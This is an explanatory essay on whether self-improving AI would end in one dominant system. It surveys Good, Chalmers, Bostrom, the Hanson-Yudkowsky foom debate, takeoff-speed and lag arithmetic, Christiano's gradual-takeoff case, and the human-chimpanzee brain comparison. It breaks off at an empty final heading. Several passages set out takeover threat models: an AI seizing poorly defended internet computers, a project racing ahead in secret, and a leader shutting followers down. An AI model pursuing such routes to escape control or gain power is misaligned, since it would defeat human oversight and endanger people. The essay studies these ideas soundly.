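# Would self-improving AI end in a single dominant system? Recursive self-improvement, computing power and intelligence beyond the human level

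## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, then using that AI to build still better AI. Humans may still do part of the work. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term just as broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He includes projects where people do nearly all the work and projects where AI does all of it, systems that rewrite their own files and systems that build entirely new ones, and loops that soon stop as well as loops that run away.

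Writers on AI have asked since at least 1959 where a loop of self-improvement would end. On one view, a small lead would grow until a single system, or the company or state that owned it, dominated all others. On another, rivals would catch up before that happened by copying, hiring or buying what they lacked. The question is now practical because AI does a growing share of AI research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described in September 2026 how it uses AI to speed up its work. At the same time, its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

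The case for a single winner joins three claims:

- Self-improvement makes competitors consolidate, because whoever is ahead pulls further ahead.
- Capability keeps rising with computing power past the human level.
- Small gains in intelligence bring large gains in power, meaning the ability to bring about outcomes in the world against opposition. (The ability to solve problems is something else.)

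The case fails if any of the three is missing. Without a feedback loop, the follower reaches the same point as the leader some months later. If ability tops out just above the best humans, the leader reaches that limit early and the others catch up. If extra intelligence does not turn into power, the leader may have the best scientist in the world but no way to make anyone obey. One state or firm might still come to dominate, for example by conquest, but self-improving AI would not be the reason.

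### I. J. Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the feedback loop its classic statement. It takes only a few lines:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
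4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Later authors often end the quotation before the condition that the machine be docile. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it.

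The move from step 3 to step 4 depends on at least three premises that Good did not state, though he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come.

One assumption is that design ability grows with intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, proposes the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports it with the example of the computer pioneer Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. This is a fair objection to the example, but it does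 less damage to the argument, because Chalmers also gives a version that doesn't depend on general intelligence. In that version, self-improvement needs only some capacity whose growth makes it easier to build systems with more of it, and programming ability is a plausible candidate.

Good also assumed that the loop can be repeated, with one system building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Ord points out that the 1965 text only implies this. Some ways of making a mind don't allow this repetition. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but Chalmers remarks that doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a human brain in software might have the same limitation, since better copying would not make the mind cleverer than the original. Software that learns from data looks much easier to extend.

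The argument depends most on the premise that the gains do not shrink too fast. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more capable than the last, machines are about 117 times as capable after fifty generations. In an example Chalmers offers as a way the thesis could fail, a 10 percent gain yields only 5 percent at the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. This is also recursive self-improvement, and it never stops, but capability levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

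Thorstad argues that research normally yields shrinking gains because the easy discoveries come early. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling roughly every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold. This supports Thorstad's point, but it also shows that progress can continue, as it did here because the industry added more people and money. An AI workforce that grows with each round of self-improvement might supply that extra effort by itself. Whether it would grow fast enough is an empirical question that Good's argument cannot settle.

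The argument also does not establish how quickly AI would improve. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a speed-up, driven by feedback, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chalmers's careful version requires only that far-greater-than-human AI follow "soon after" AI that exceeds the best humans, which he defines as within decades. The argument could therefore be sound and still leave the world plenty of time to react.

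### From a fast loop to a single winner

Good compared machines with people but not with each other. Six laboratories could each have an intelligence explosion in the same year, and the five steps don't imply that one laboratory's system would dominate the others.

Faster progress can favour dominance because it turns the same lag into a larger capability gap. The lag is the calendar time by which a follower trails the leader, and the capability gap is the difference in what their systems can do at one moment. If a follower is six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If a feedback loop cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lag makes it 64 times as capable. This is why Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The arithmetic assumes a fixed lag, but diffusion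 can shorten it. Diffusion is the spread of methods, models and know-how from the leader to others through publication, imitation, hiring, purchase or theft.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. That is a very high bar. In a guest note to Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same reckoning, a team that started with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce everybody if it can overpower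 the world's armies. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries.

It can be hard to tell whether anyone has such an advantage. Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether the United States had one in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One thought that an immediate attack on Soviet cities could have brought world domination. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing.

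A singleton is an arrangement of the whole world, unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead that its holder may or may not use. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify. The inhabitants might each pursue their own ends, much as citizens of a liberal state do now. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. But that forecast has no date and covers every form a singleton might take, so it lends little support to the narrower idea that one AI project will outgrow the rest.

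The word "convergence" causes confusion here because people use it for three different outcomes:

- Consolidation: many competitors become one because one of them wins.
- Convergence of design: all self-improving systems end up with the same architecture, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has theorised.
- Convergence by agreement: separate systems keep their separate existence but act as one.

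Bostrom describes two ways that agreement could produce a singleton without one party defeating the others. All advanced individuals or cultures might come to hold fundamentally the same values. Or a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another might spread until holdouts find it in their interest to join.

AI systems could easily converge on one design without a single system becoming dominant, and the reverse is also possible. Two hostile states could run identical AI systems and remain separate powers. One system could also defeat a dozen rivals built on quite different principles. Anyone who argues that there will be a single ruler because all minds tend towards one design would therefore also need to show that systems with identical designs would share goals and cooperate.

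### Ways to exceed the human level

All of this assumes that intelligence can exceed the human level. The British computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent, but he gave no evidence for the figure. Chalmers makes the weaker claim that humans are unlikely to be at the limit of possible intelligence, and he allows that there might be no easy way to get from minds like ours to greater intelligence.

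"More intelligent" can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide in the same reading group, compares them to the ways a baker can be better, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Bostrom's book has a term for each.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A researcher who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Hardware could allow large speedups, since electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons.

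A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. If those minds are software, copying them adds more. Ten thousand copies of a competent AI programmer could check ten thousand files at once. The gain depends on dividing up the task, because ten people looking for the same fact will find it only slightly sooner than one. Companies and academic fields already combine many minds, but they don't meet the definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, which requires the whole to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.

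A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans and can do intellectual work that is in practice impossible for them. The usual comparison is with other animals, such as a mouse, which would not learn algebra even if it had a thousand years.

These forms of intelligence differ in how easily a rival can match them. A developer can get more speed and more copies by buying hardware, so a rich follower can get them too. Better thinking may depend on a discovery that the leader keeps secret. But Bostrom holds that each form could eventually produce the others, so enough fast copies might work out how to think better.

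### What more computing buys

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Capability is linear in compute if the two rise in proportion, so that ten times the compute gives ten times the capability. Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. The table sets capability at 1 for one unit of compute under both rules. If C is compute, the linear column is C and the logarithmic column is 1 + log₁₀ C.

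| Compute | Capability, linear rule | Capability, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

A leader has 1,000 units and its rival has 100. The leader is 900 points ahead on the linear rule but one point ahead on the logarithmic rule. Its logarithmic lead was the same when it had 10 units and the rival had 1.

Thorstad argues that the logarithmic column better matches the record. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in compute has brought at best linear gains on the usual measures. Thorstad adds that assuming intelligence rises in proportion to hardware leads to an absurd conclusion. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

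Both sides need to specify how they measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the explosion argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. The terms "linear" and "logarithmic" therefore mean nothing until the measure is specified, and even then they don't tell us the practical value of a one-point gain. One more point might bring a slightly better weather forecast, or it might bring the ability to break into a rival's computers.

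So the table cannot settle the claim about power. The best-known reason to believe that claim comes from our own species. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom says that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. But *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) raises the possibility of a system that is extremely intelligent and has no power, if power is the capacity to act in the real world.

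Chalmers argues that most of the capacities people worry about, such as making weapons or taking over the world, do not amplify themselves. They will grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with the capacity driving self-improvement, and a correlation that holds among humans may not hold among machines. Grace observes that AI systems could together outperform the whole human race without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

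## The 2008 debate: could one project outrun the rest of the world?

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, the transcript of a 2011 live debate and some later restatements. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself explosively.

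Both men thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and neither expected growth to stay slow. Hanson thought past economic transitions gave reason to watch for a jump to growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. If the world economy now doubles about every sixteen years, it would then double in between six days and two months. They disagreed about locality, meaning whether this growth would happen inside one project or across a whole economy. Kaj Sotala's summary in the book gives each man's odds that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

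### The company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are good for improving one another, and it sells almost nothing. It plans to keep improving the tools in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

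The closest real case he knew of was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in detail years before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team working on the right thing, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

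Hanson thought Engelbart failed because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain. Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other, but it does show that a head start and a correct vision are not enough.

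Hanson then listed the conditions that affect how far ahead the best competitor finishes. Unequal resources widen the lead, and so does a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Shared standards, reliance on one another's products and leaks of information narrow it. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added other conditions, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work and whether rivals can use the same thing at the same time. Any number of parties can use one good design, but an AI that took over the internet's badly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

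### Yudkowsky's argument for one winner

Yudkowsky's case starts from feedback, which he compares to reinvesting the interest on a bond in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). An investor who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, so the total paid out grows linearly, y = mt. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth, where dy/dt = my and y = e^(mt). Technology has grown roughly exponentially even though human brains have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky concluded that if technology also improved the researchers, growth should be faster than exponential.

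He sketched this with a simple model in which computing power normally grows as y = e^t. If the researchers run on the computers, they think faster as the hardware improves. The equation then becomes dy/dt = e^y, and its solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at a finite time, C. Yudkowsky meant the model to hold only for as long as hardware progress would otherwise have stayed exponential, and he did not believe in the infinity. But he thought such a loop would either fizzle out or speed up explosively ("go foom"), because only a very exact law of diminishing returns would produce a takeoff at a speed comfortable for humans.

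A reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that the bond comparison doesn't fix the growth rate m. The doubling time is about fourteen years if m is 0.05 a year and about five days if m is 50 a year, so predicting the speed of growth requires an estimate of m. Hanson objected more broadly that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the combined result is usually plain exponential growth. A model that keeps only two of those factors and leaves out diminishing returns will easily predict infinite growth.

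The equations also don't specify how many projects there are, and they would describe one machine in a basement as well as they describe the computer industry. Yudkowsky therefore needed separate arguments for locality, and he gave two.

The first concerns sudden windfalls. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its present plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a great many legally. In Yudkowsky's example, 10,000 times the computing power makes the AI only ten times faster at finding improvements, but each improvement is worth more than before because it runs on 10,000 times as much hardware. He compares this to piling up uranium, where a reaction that was dying out can become self-sustaining once the pile is big enough. A rival without the windfall would still be improving at the original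 slow pace.

The second argument is that self-improvements are hard to trade. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple, their later thoughts about apples are in effect in different languages. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI built on a different design. Yudkowsky noted that in 2008 nobody writing a new AI program could buy learned knowledge to plug into it. He argued that AIs clever enough to translate between designs would also be clever enough to do AI theory, and that the takeoff would have begun by then.

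### Hanson's reply, and how the two forecasts have aged

Hanson answered that almost every new technology arrives in many styles and then settles on a standard, and that people who stick with odd standards fall behind. He distinguished a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many separate things it has learned. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, and developers share most of it, the whole AI sector might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

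Hanson also considered what would happen if a system could find twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its effectiveness and so helped it find the next. Together they would make it about a million times more capable (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), which he thought was nowhere near enough. There are more than eight billion people, so an AI that starts below the level of one person would have to become many billions of times more capable to outmatch everybody. He guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario involved an improvement of over twenty orders of magnitude, or more than sixty doublings, in roughly a week.

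Yudkowsky said this was not his claim. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement that would let it develop nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He said a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument just as well. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy difficult but hardly unheard of. This is a concession, or at least a change in what his argument depends on, because a two-year takeoff could not succeed through speed alone, as a one-week takeoff could. It would also require that nobody finds out or that nobody manages to respond.

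Eighteen years on, neither man's picture of the technology looks right. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but large language models have come much closer to that than he expected. He was right, though, that AI would have to inherit a vast amount of human knowledge. Yudkowsky was "emphatically not" using neural networks, which today's leading systems use. He also expected AI designs to be too different for much sharing, but today's language models have broadly similar designs, and developers routinely build on one another's published methods and train their models on other models' outputs.

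Yudkowsky allowed that researchers might improve an AI fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability, without the AI doing much to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said in advance that it would count against him to some degree. Progress since 2008 has looked a lot like this. But he also thought the steepest climb would come only once an AI could do AI research as well as people do, and smooth progress up to that point doesn't rule it out.

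The two men debated in person in 2011, on the proposition that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured the proposition 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson won, but he thought the result probably revealed little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

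Hanson based his case, both in the debate and in a 2013 restatement, on history. He argued that overall growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly three times in the past few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In his view, the gains spread more equally each time because there were better ways of sharing innovations. Other apes had no chance to copy humans, but countries that industrialised late could still prosper. Yudkowsky objected that anybody can pick a favourite set of precedents. Three cases give only limited support for a trend, and Hanson himself called the evidence useful but weak.

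### Why the most knowledgeable country is not far ahead

In 2013 Yudkowsky raised a problem for his own side. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country with the most should keep pulling further ahead of the next, but this doesn't happen. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Gaps were large between societies that had little contact. The Americas before Columbus were far behind Europe, and China, long fairly isolated, was at times ahead of Europe and at times behind it.

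So compounding knowledge can produce a runaway leader, but only if the knowledge doesn't spread to competitors. The question is then whether an AI's improvements to itself would spread less than a country's inventions do.

A self-improving AI's advances might well stay with the project that built it. Ideas can spread when engineers change jobs or when rivals take apart a product on sale. An AI that changes its own code inside a secure building offers neither route, and few people, or none, may understand the change. By the time anybody copies the first improvement, the leader may have made several more. Some of the leader's gains, such as chips and electricity, cannot leak at all.

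On the other hand, software is far easier to copy than a steelworks. A thief who gets the complete files of an AI system has every improvement made so far, including those that nobody understands. Suppose the thief needs eight weeks to get the copy running while the leader's capability doubles every two weeks. After those four doublings, the leader is 16 times as capable as the copy. If the copy then improves itself at the same rate, that ratio stays the same, so one theft would limit the lead without removing it.

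The leader may also sell its advantage. In Benjamin Ross Hoffman's framework *Paths to singleton*, much depends on whether a project earns more by selling its advances or by hoarding them. If selling earns more, anyone with capital can keep up. Even a project that keeps its methods secret may find it most profitable to rent out its AI, and a rich rival could then use that AI to help build its own. Imitators can also concentrate on things they know to be possible, while the leader has to search without knowing what will work.

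In this framework, hoarding wins if a leading project can at some point afford to stop maximising its income for a while and put all of its AI's work into self-improvement, hoping to get too far ahead to catch before the money runs out. Diminishing returns might prevent this. Hoffman's example is an efficiency worth half a cent per sale, which would repay the cost of finding it for a chain with thousands of restaurants but not for a single restaurant. Similarly, a project far ahead of the rest of the economy may find that further intelligence isn't yet worth its cost.

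Leaks between AI systems would not necessarily help people. Yudkowsky argued that even if many AIs traded improvements freely, nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. Humans might therefore fall behind all the AIs even if no single project won. Hanson thought AIs would hesitate to turn on humans, because doing so would threaten the property rights and other institutions that kept the peace among the AIs.

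### How long is the takeoff, and how long is the lag?

Bostrom's 2014 book turned the dispute into a comparison between the length of the takeoff, from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and the usual lag between competing projects. If the takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will be going through it at once. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible, since past technology races have had lags of about that size. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

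If the follower is L months behind and capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power L/T. The table starts from a lag of six months. The second column keeps that lag fixed as progress speeds up, and the last two columns let it shrink in step.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's multiple if the lag stays at six months | Lag if it shrinks in step | Leader's multiple then |
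|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 64 | 1 month | 2 |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000 | 2 weeks | 2 |

The size of the lead depends on which assumption is nearer the truth. If followers copy ten times faster whenever leaders invent ten times faster, an intelligence explosion leaves the leader's multiple unchanged. Many intermediate cases are possible. If capability starts to double every month instead of every six, and the lag falls only from six months to three, the leader is 8 times ahead.

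The length of the takeoff matters because growth has to stop somewhere. Suppose each project's capability doubles ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level, and then levels off. If capability doubles every month, the leader takes ten months, and a follower six months behind starts when the leader is at 64 times its starting level. The leader is never more than 64 times as capable as the follower, and its advantage shrinks after the tenth month as the follower catches up. If capability doubles every two weeks, the leader finishes in twenty weeks, about six weeks before the follower starts. It is about a thousand times as capable as the follower for those six weeks, and the follower then takes about twenty more weeks to catch up. To dominate permanently, the leader would have to use its advantage before then, for instance by shutting the follower down.

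A comment by Grace complicates the idea that one project could take off alone. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system starts to produce most of its own improvement. Before that point, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which Grace notes is probably improving about as fast as the project.

Some experts still believe that one project could gain a runaway lead. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) survey expert opinion and describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. They quote an investor pitch in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

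Whether the gap can only grow depends partly on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the leader is at 2 and the follower at 1, and both double three times. They are then at 16 and 8, so the difference has grown from 1 to 8, but the leader is still twice as capable. For the ratio to grow as well, the leader must be improving proportionally faster than the follower at that moment. This can happen if each generation of AI shortens the next doubling, because the leader reaches the shorter doublings first. It won't happen if copying speeds up enough.

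### Can a gradual takeoff still produce a winner?

Many people who doubted a sudden takeoff also assumed that no single party would come to dominate. In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the second belief doesn't follow from the first. He granted that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. But he thought that on several occasions in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. One of his examples was Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. If history runs ten to a hundred times faster, thirty years of progress takes three years at the slower rate and less than four months at the faster one. Leads of that size between rival projects are ordinary, so he put the chance that one project could take over at 30 percent or more.

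In a later review he withdrew this argument. He had sped up innovation but left the lead unchanged in calendar time, using the second column of the table and overlooking the fourth. If AI makes invention ten times faster, it may also speed up copying, spying and reverse engineering, and a three-year lead would then shrink. If it shrank to a tenth, it would be worth only three years of progress at the old rate, the same as before the speedup.

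Critics also objected that most projects depend on other people's private innovations, which they get by trading. A project that hoarded its discoveries, as he imagined, would have to outdo a whole network of firms that sell to one another. This is Hanson's old point about interdependence, and it seems strong for any project that still buys its chips, power and data from others.

However, the correction doesn't show that the lag would shrink in full proportion to the speed-up in development. AI can read a rival's paper or copy its code at machine speed, but building a data centre, getting a permit or placing a spy would take about as long as before, at least until robots and AI officials do those jobs too. The lag seems more likely to shrink partly, as in the case where it only halved, than to stay the same or shrink in full proportion.

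It is also unclear whether a project would need a thirty-year lead. Readers of Grace's guide debated the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Some attributed the victories to disease and to the many local people who joined the Spanish side. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too, and that it might advise one side in a human war and be in charge when the war ended.

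### Christiano's case for gradual and shared progress

Christiano, whose estimate of a 10,000-fold productivity gain set a high bar for world domination, has made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. In 2018 he gave it a testable definition, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This would be gradual only in the sense that the world would get some warning, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, faster than any on record.

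His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. An AI that does research brilliantly would be worth a fortune, so one that does it passably would be worth a good deal, and many people will try to build it earlier, with worse methods and more money. By the time the brilliant AI arrives, passable ones will already be at work throughout the economy, and it will have to outpace a world whose progress they have sped up. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the 2008 exchange as the prelude to this later dispute. Hanson too had pictured a chain in which each invention leads to the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

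The argument is weaker if the passable version is not much use. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful once somebody adds the last gear. He saw the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a slight hint that such thresholds exist. Nobody would pay much for the machine without that gear, so whoever added it would have no competitors selling earlier versions. AI products that already earn money make this less plausible for AI in general, but they don't rule out a threshold at some particular ability, such as running a whole research programme without help.

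In a note on Grace's guide, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. He described one way a company could gain such an advantage without a sudden leap in ability. The company might own 0.01 percent of the world's resources, mostly in the form of a capacity for AI research. If the world abruptly discovered that this capacity mattered most, the company might hold 90 percent. A slow revaluation would do much less harm, because others would have time to buy in.

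He also doubted that a firm could turn economic success into conquest. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. A firm that dominated the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's. This argument assumes that a government could still overpower the firm, and it does not apply if the government itself is in the lead.

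### What the two sides would need to measure

The disagreement comes down to a handful of quantities:

- How much of AI progress comes from a few large insights. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and architecture mostly deep insight. Hanson thought that most of the value in any field comes from many small improvements.
- What share of the leader's progress it makes for itself, and what share it buys, borrows or copies. UberTool needs the first share to be close to 100 percent.
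- How fast capability doubles once AI does the research, and for how many doublings this goes on. Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff and Christiano's four-year doubling of world output are closer in time than the names "hard" and "gradual" suggest, although one measures a single AI and the other a whole economy.
- How much the lag shrinks when progress speeds up. With monthly doublings, the leader is 64 times ahead if a six-month lag doesn't shrink at all, 8 times if it halves, and twice if it falls to one month.
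- How large a multiple is enough to overpower everybody else. Christiano's answer for a billion-dollar project was in the thousands, and anyone who takes the Spanish conquests as a guide will put it far lower.

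## Humans and other apes: did a small gain in intelligence bring a large gain in power?

Anyone who thinks that a small advantage could overpower everybody else has a much older example than the Spanish conquests. Chimpanzees are strong and clever animals, yet in the wild they survive only where people leave them enough forest. The argument from this comparison has five steps:

1. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout.
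2. The difference took only a few million years to evolve.
3. Humans now control the planet, and chimpanzees do not.
4. The difference in minds explains the difference in power.
5. So a modest change in a mind can bring a vast change in power.

To apply to AI, the argument needs a fifth step: that another modest change would do the same for machines. The first three steps are fairly secure, so most of the dispute is about the fourth and fifth.

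Even a sound version of the comparison couldn't show that one machine would displace the others, because the power in step 3 belongs to billions of people who compete with one another. Good's argument can't show this either.

### How different the two brains are

| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | about 1,400 g | about 400 g | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion | 3.1 |
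| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 6 to 7 billion | about 2.5 |

The whole-brain counts come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The counts for the cortex, the folded outer layer that matters most for planning and language, come from *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, a Neuroscience News article on work led by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Estimates vary with the method, and *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists some as high as 10.6 million years.

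The human brain seems to have much the same layout as the brains of other apes. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, argues that our brain has as many cells and uses as much energy as expected for a primate brain of its size. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has the same layers and the same proportions of cell types as the cortex of other great apes. The human brain's extra size may have a simple cause. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes it mainly to the brain's fast fetal growth continuing into infancy, through changes in how a few regulating genes work.

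Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that handles complex planning, takes up a larger share of the brain in humans than in other primates, but any increase is modest. Herculano-Houzel's team found that the share is the same. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found that the region's share of the cortex's grey matter was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and that the share of white matter beneath it was 1.7 times as large.

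Brain size can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and the elephant's cortex has fewer neurons than a chimpanzee's.

The number of cortical neurons also varies widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which some people had at least twice as many as others. The lowest count, 7.2 billion, is close to the chimpanzee figure. Some of this variation may be measurement error, but if even half of it is real, having two or three times as many neurons does not by itself explain why humans build cities and chimpanzees don't.

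### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's but says that the ratio "tells us very little", because most of the difference probably lies in how the brain works. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner.

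His argument is about how much extra thinking ability a given amount of evolution produced. He challenges the view that intelligence grows only logarithmically with hardware by pointing out that our ancestors went from an ape-like mind to a human one without anything near a hundredfold increase in brain size.

He finds a second clue in the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should then shrink and save energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

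He also sees no signs that progress became harder. Evolution did not need ten times as long for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as for the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argues that if blind mutation and selection could get such returns, researchers who also improve themselves should do better.

This is decent evidence against a steep rise in difficulty just below the human level. It is weaker evidence about what lies above, and Yudkowsky concedes that the fossil record provides hardly any numbers on the returns to a larger brain. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so further growth seems to have stopped being an advantage at some point. In evolution, an advantage means more surviving offspring, which is very different from control of a planet.

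Yudkowsky makes a related point in an earlier essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He draws intelligence as a line with a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left, then the village idiot and Einstein almost touching, and a great deal of empty space to their right. He puts the two men close together because their brains have the same parts and differ by at most a few minor genetic adjustments, although in everyday life they seem to mark the two ends of the range. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

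They were measuring different things. Yudkowsky's line shows the distance between brain designs, so the two men on it are close together. Hofstadter would be right if the line showed contributions to physics. Together, the two measures make a fairly good case that a small change in design can greatly increase what a mind can discover. Einstein had very little power, though, so whether such a change also brings power is a separate question.

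### Did shared learning do the work?

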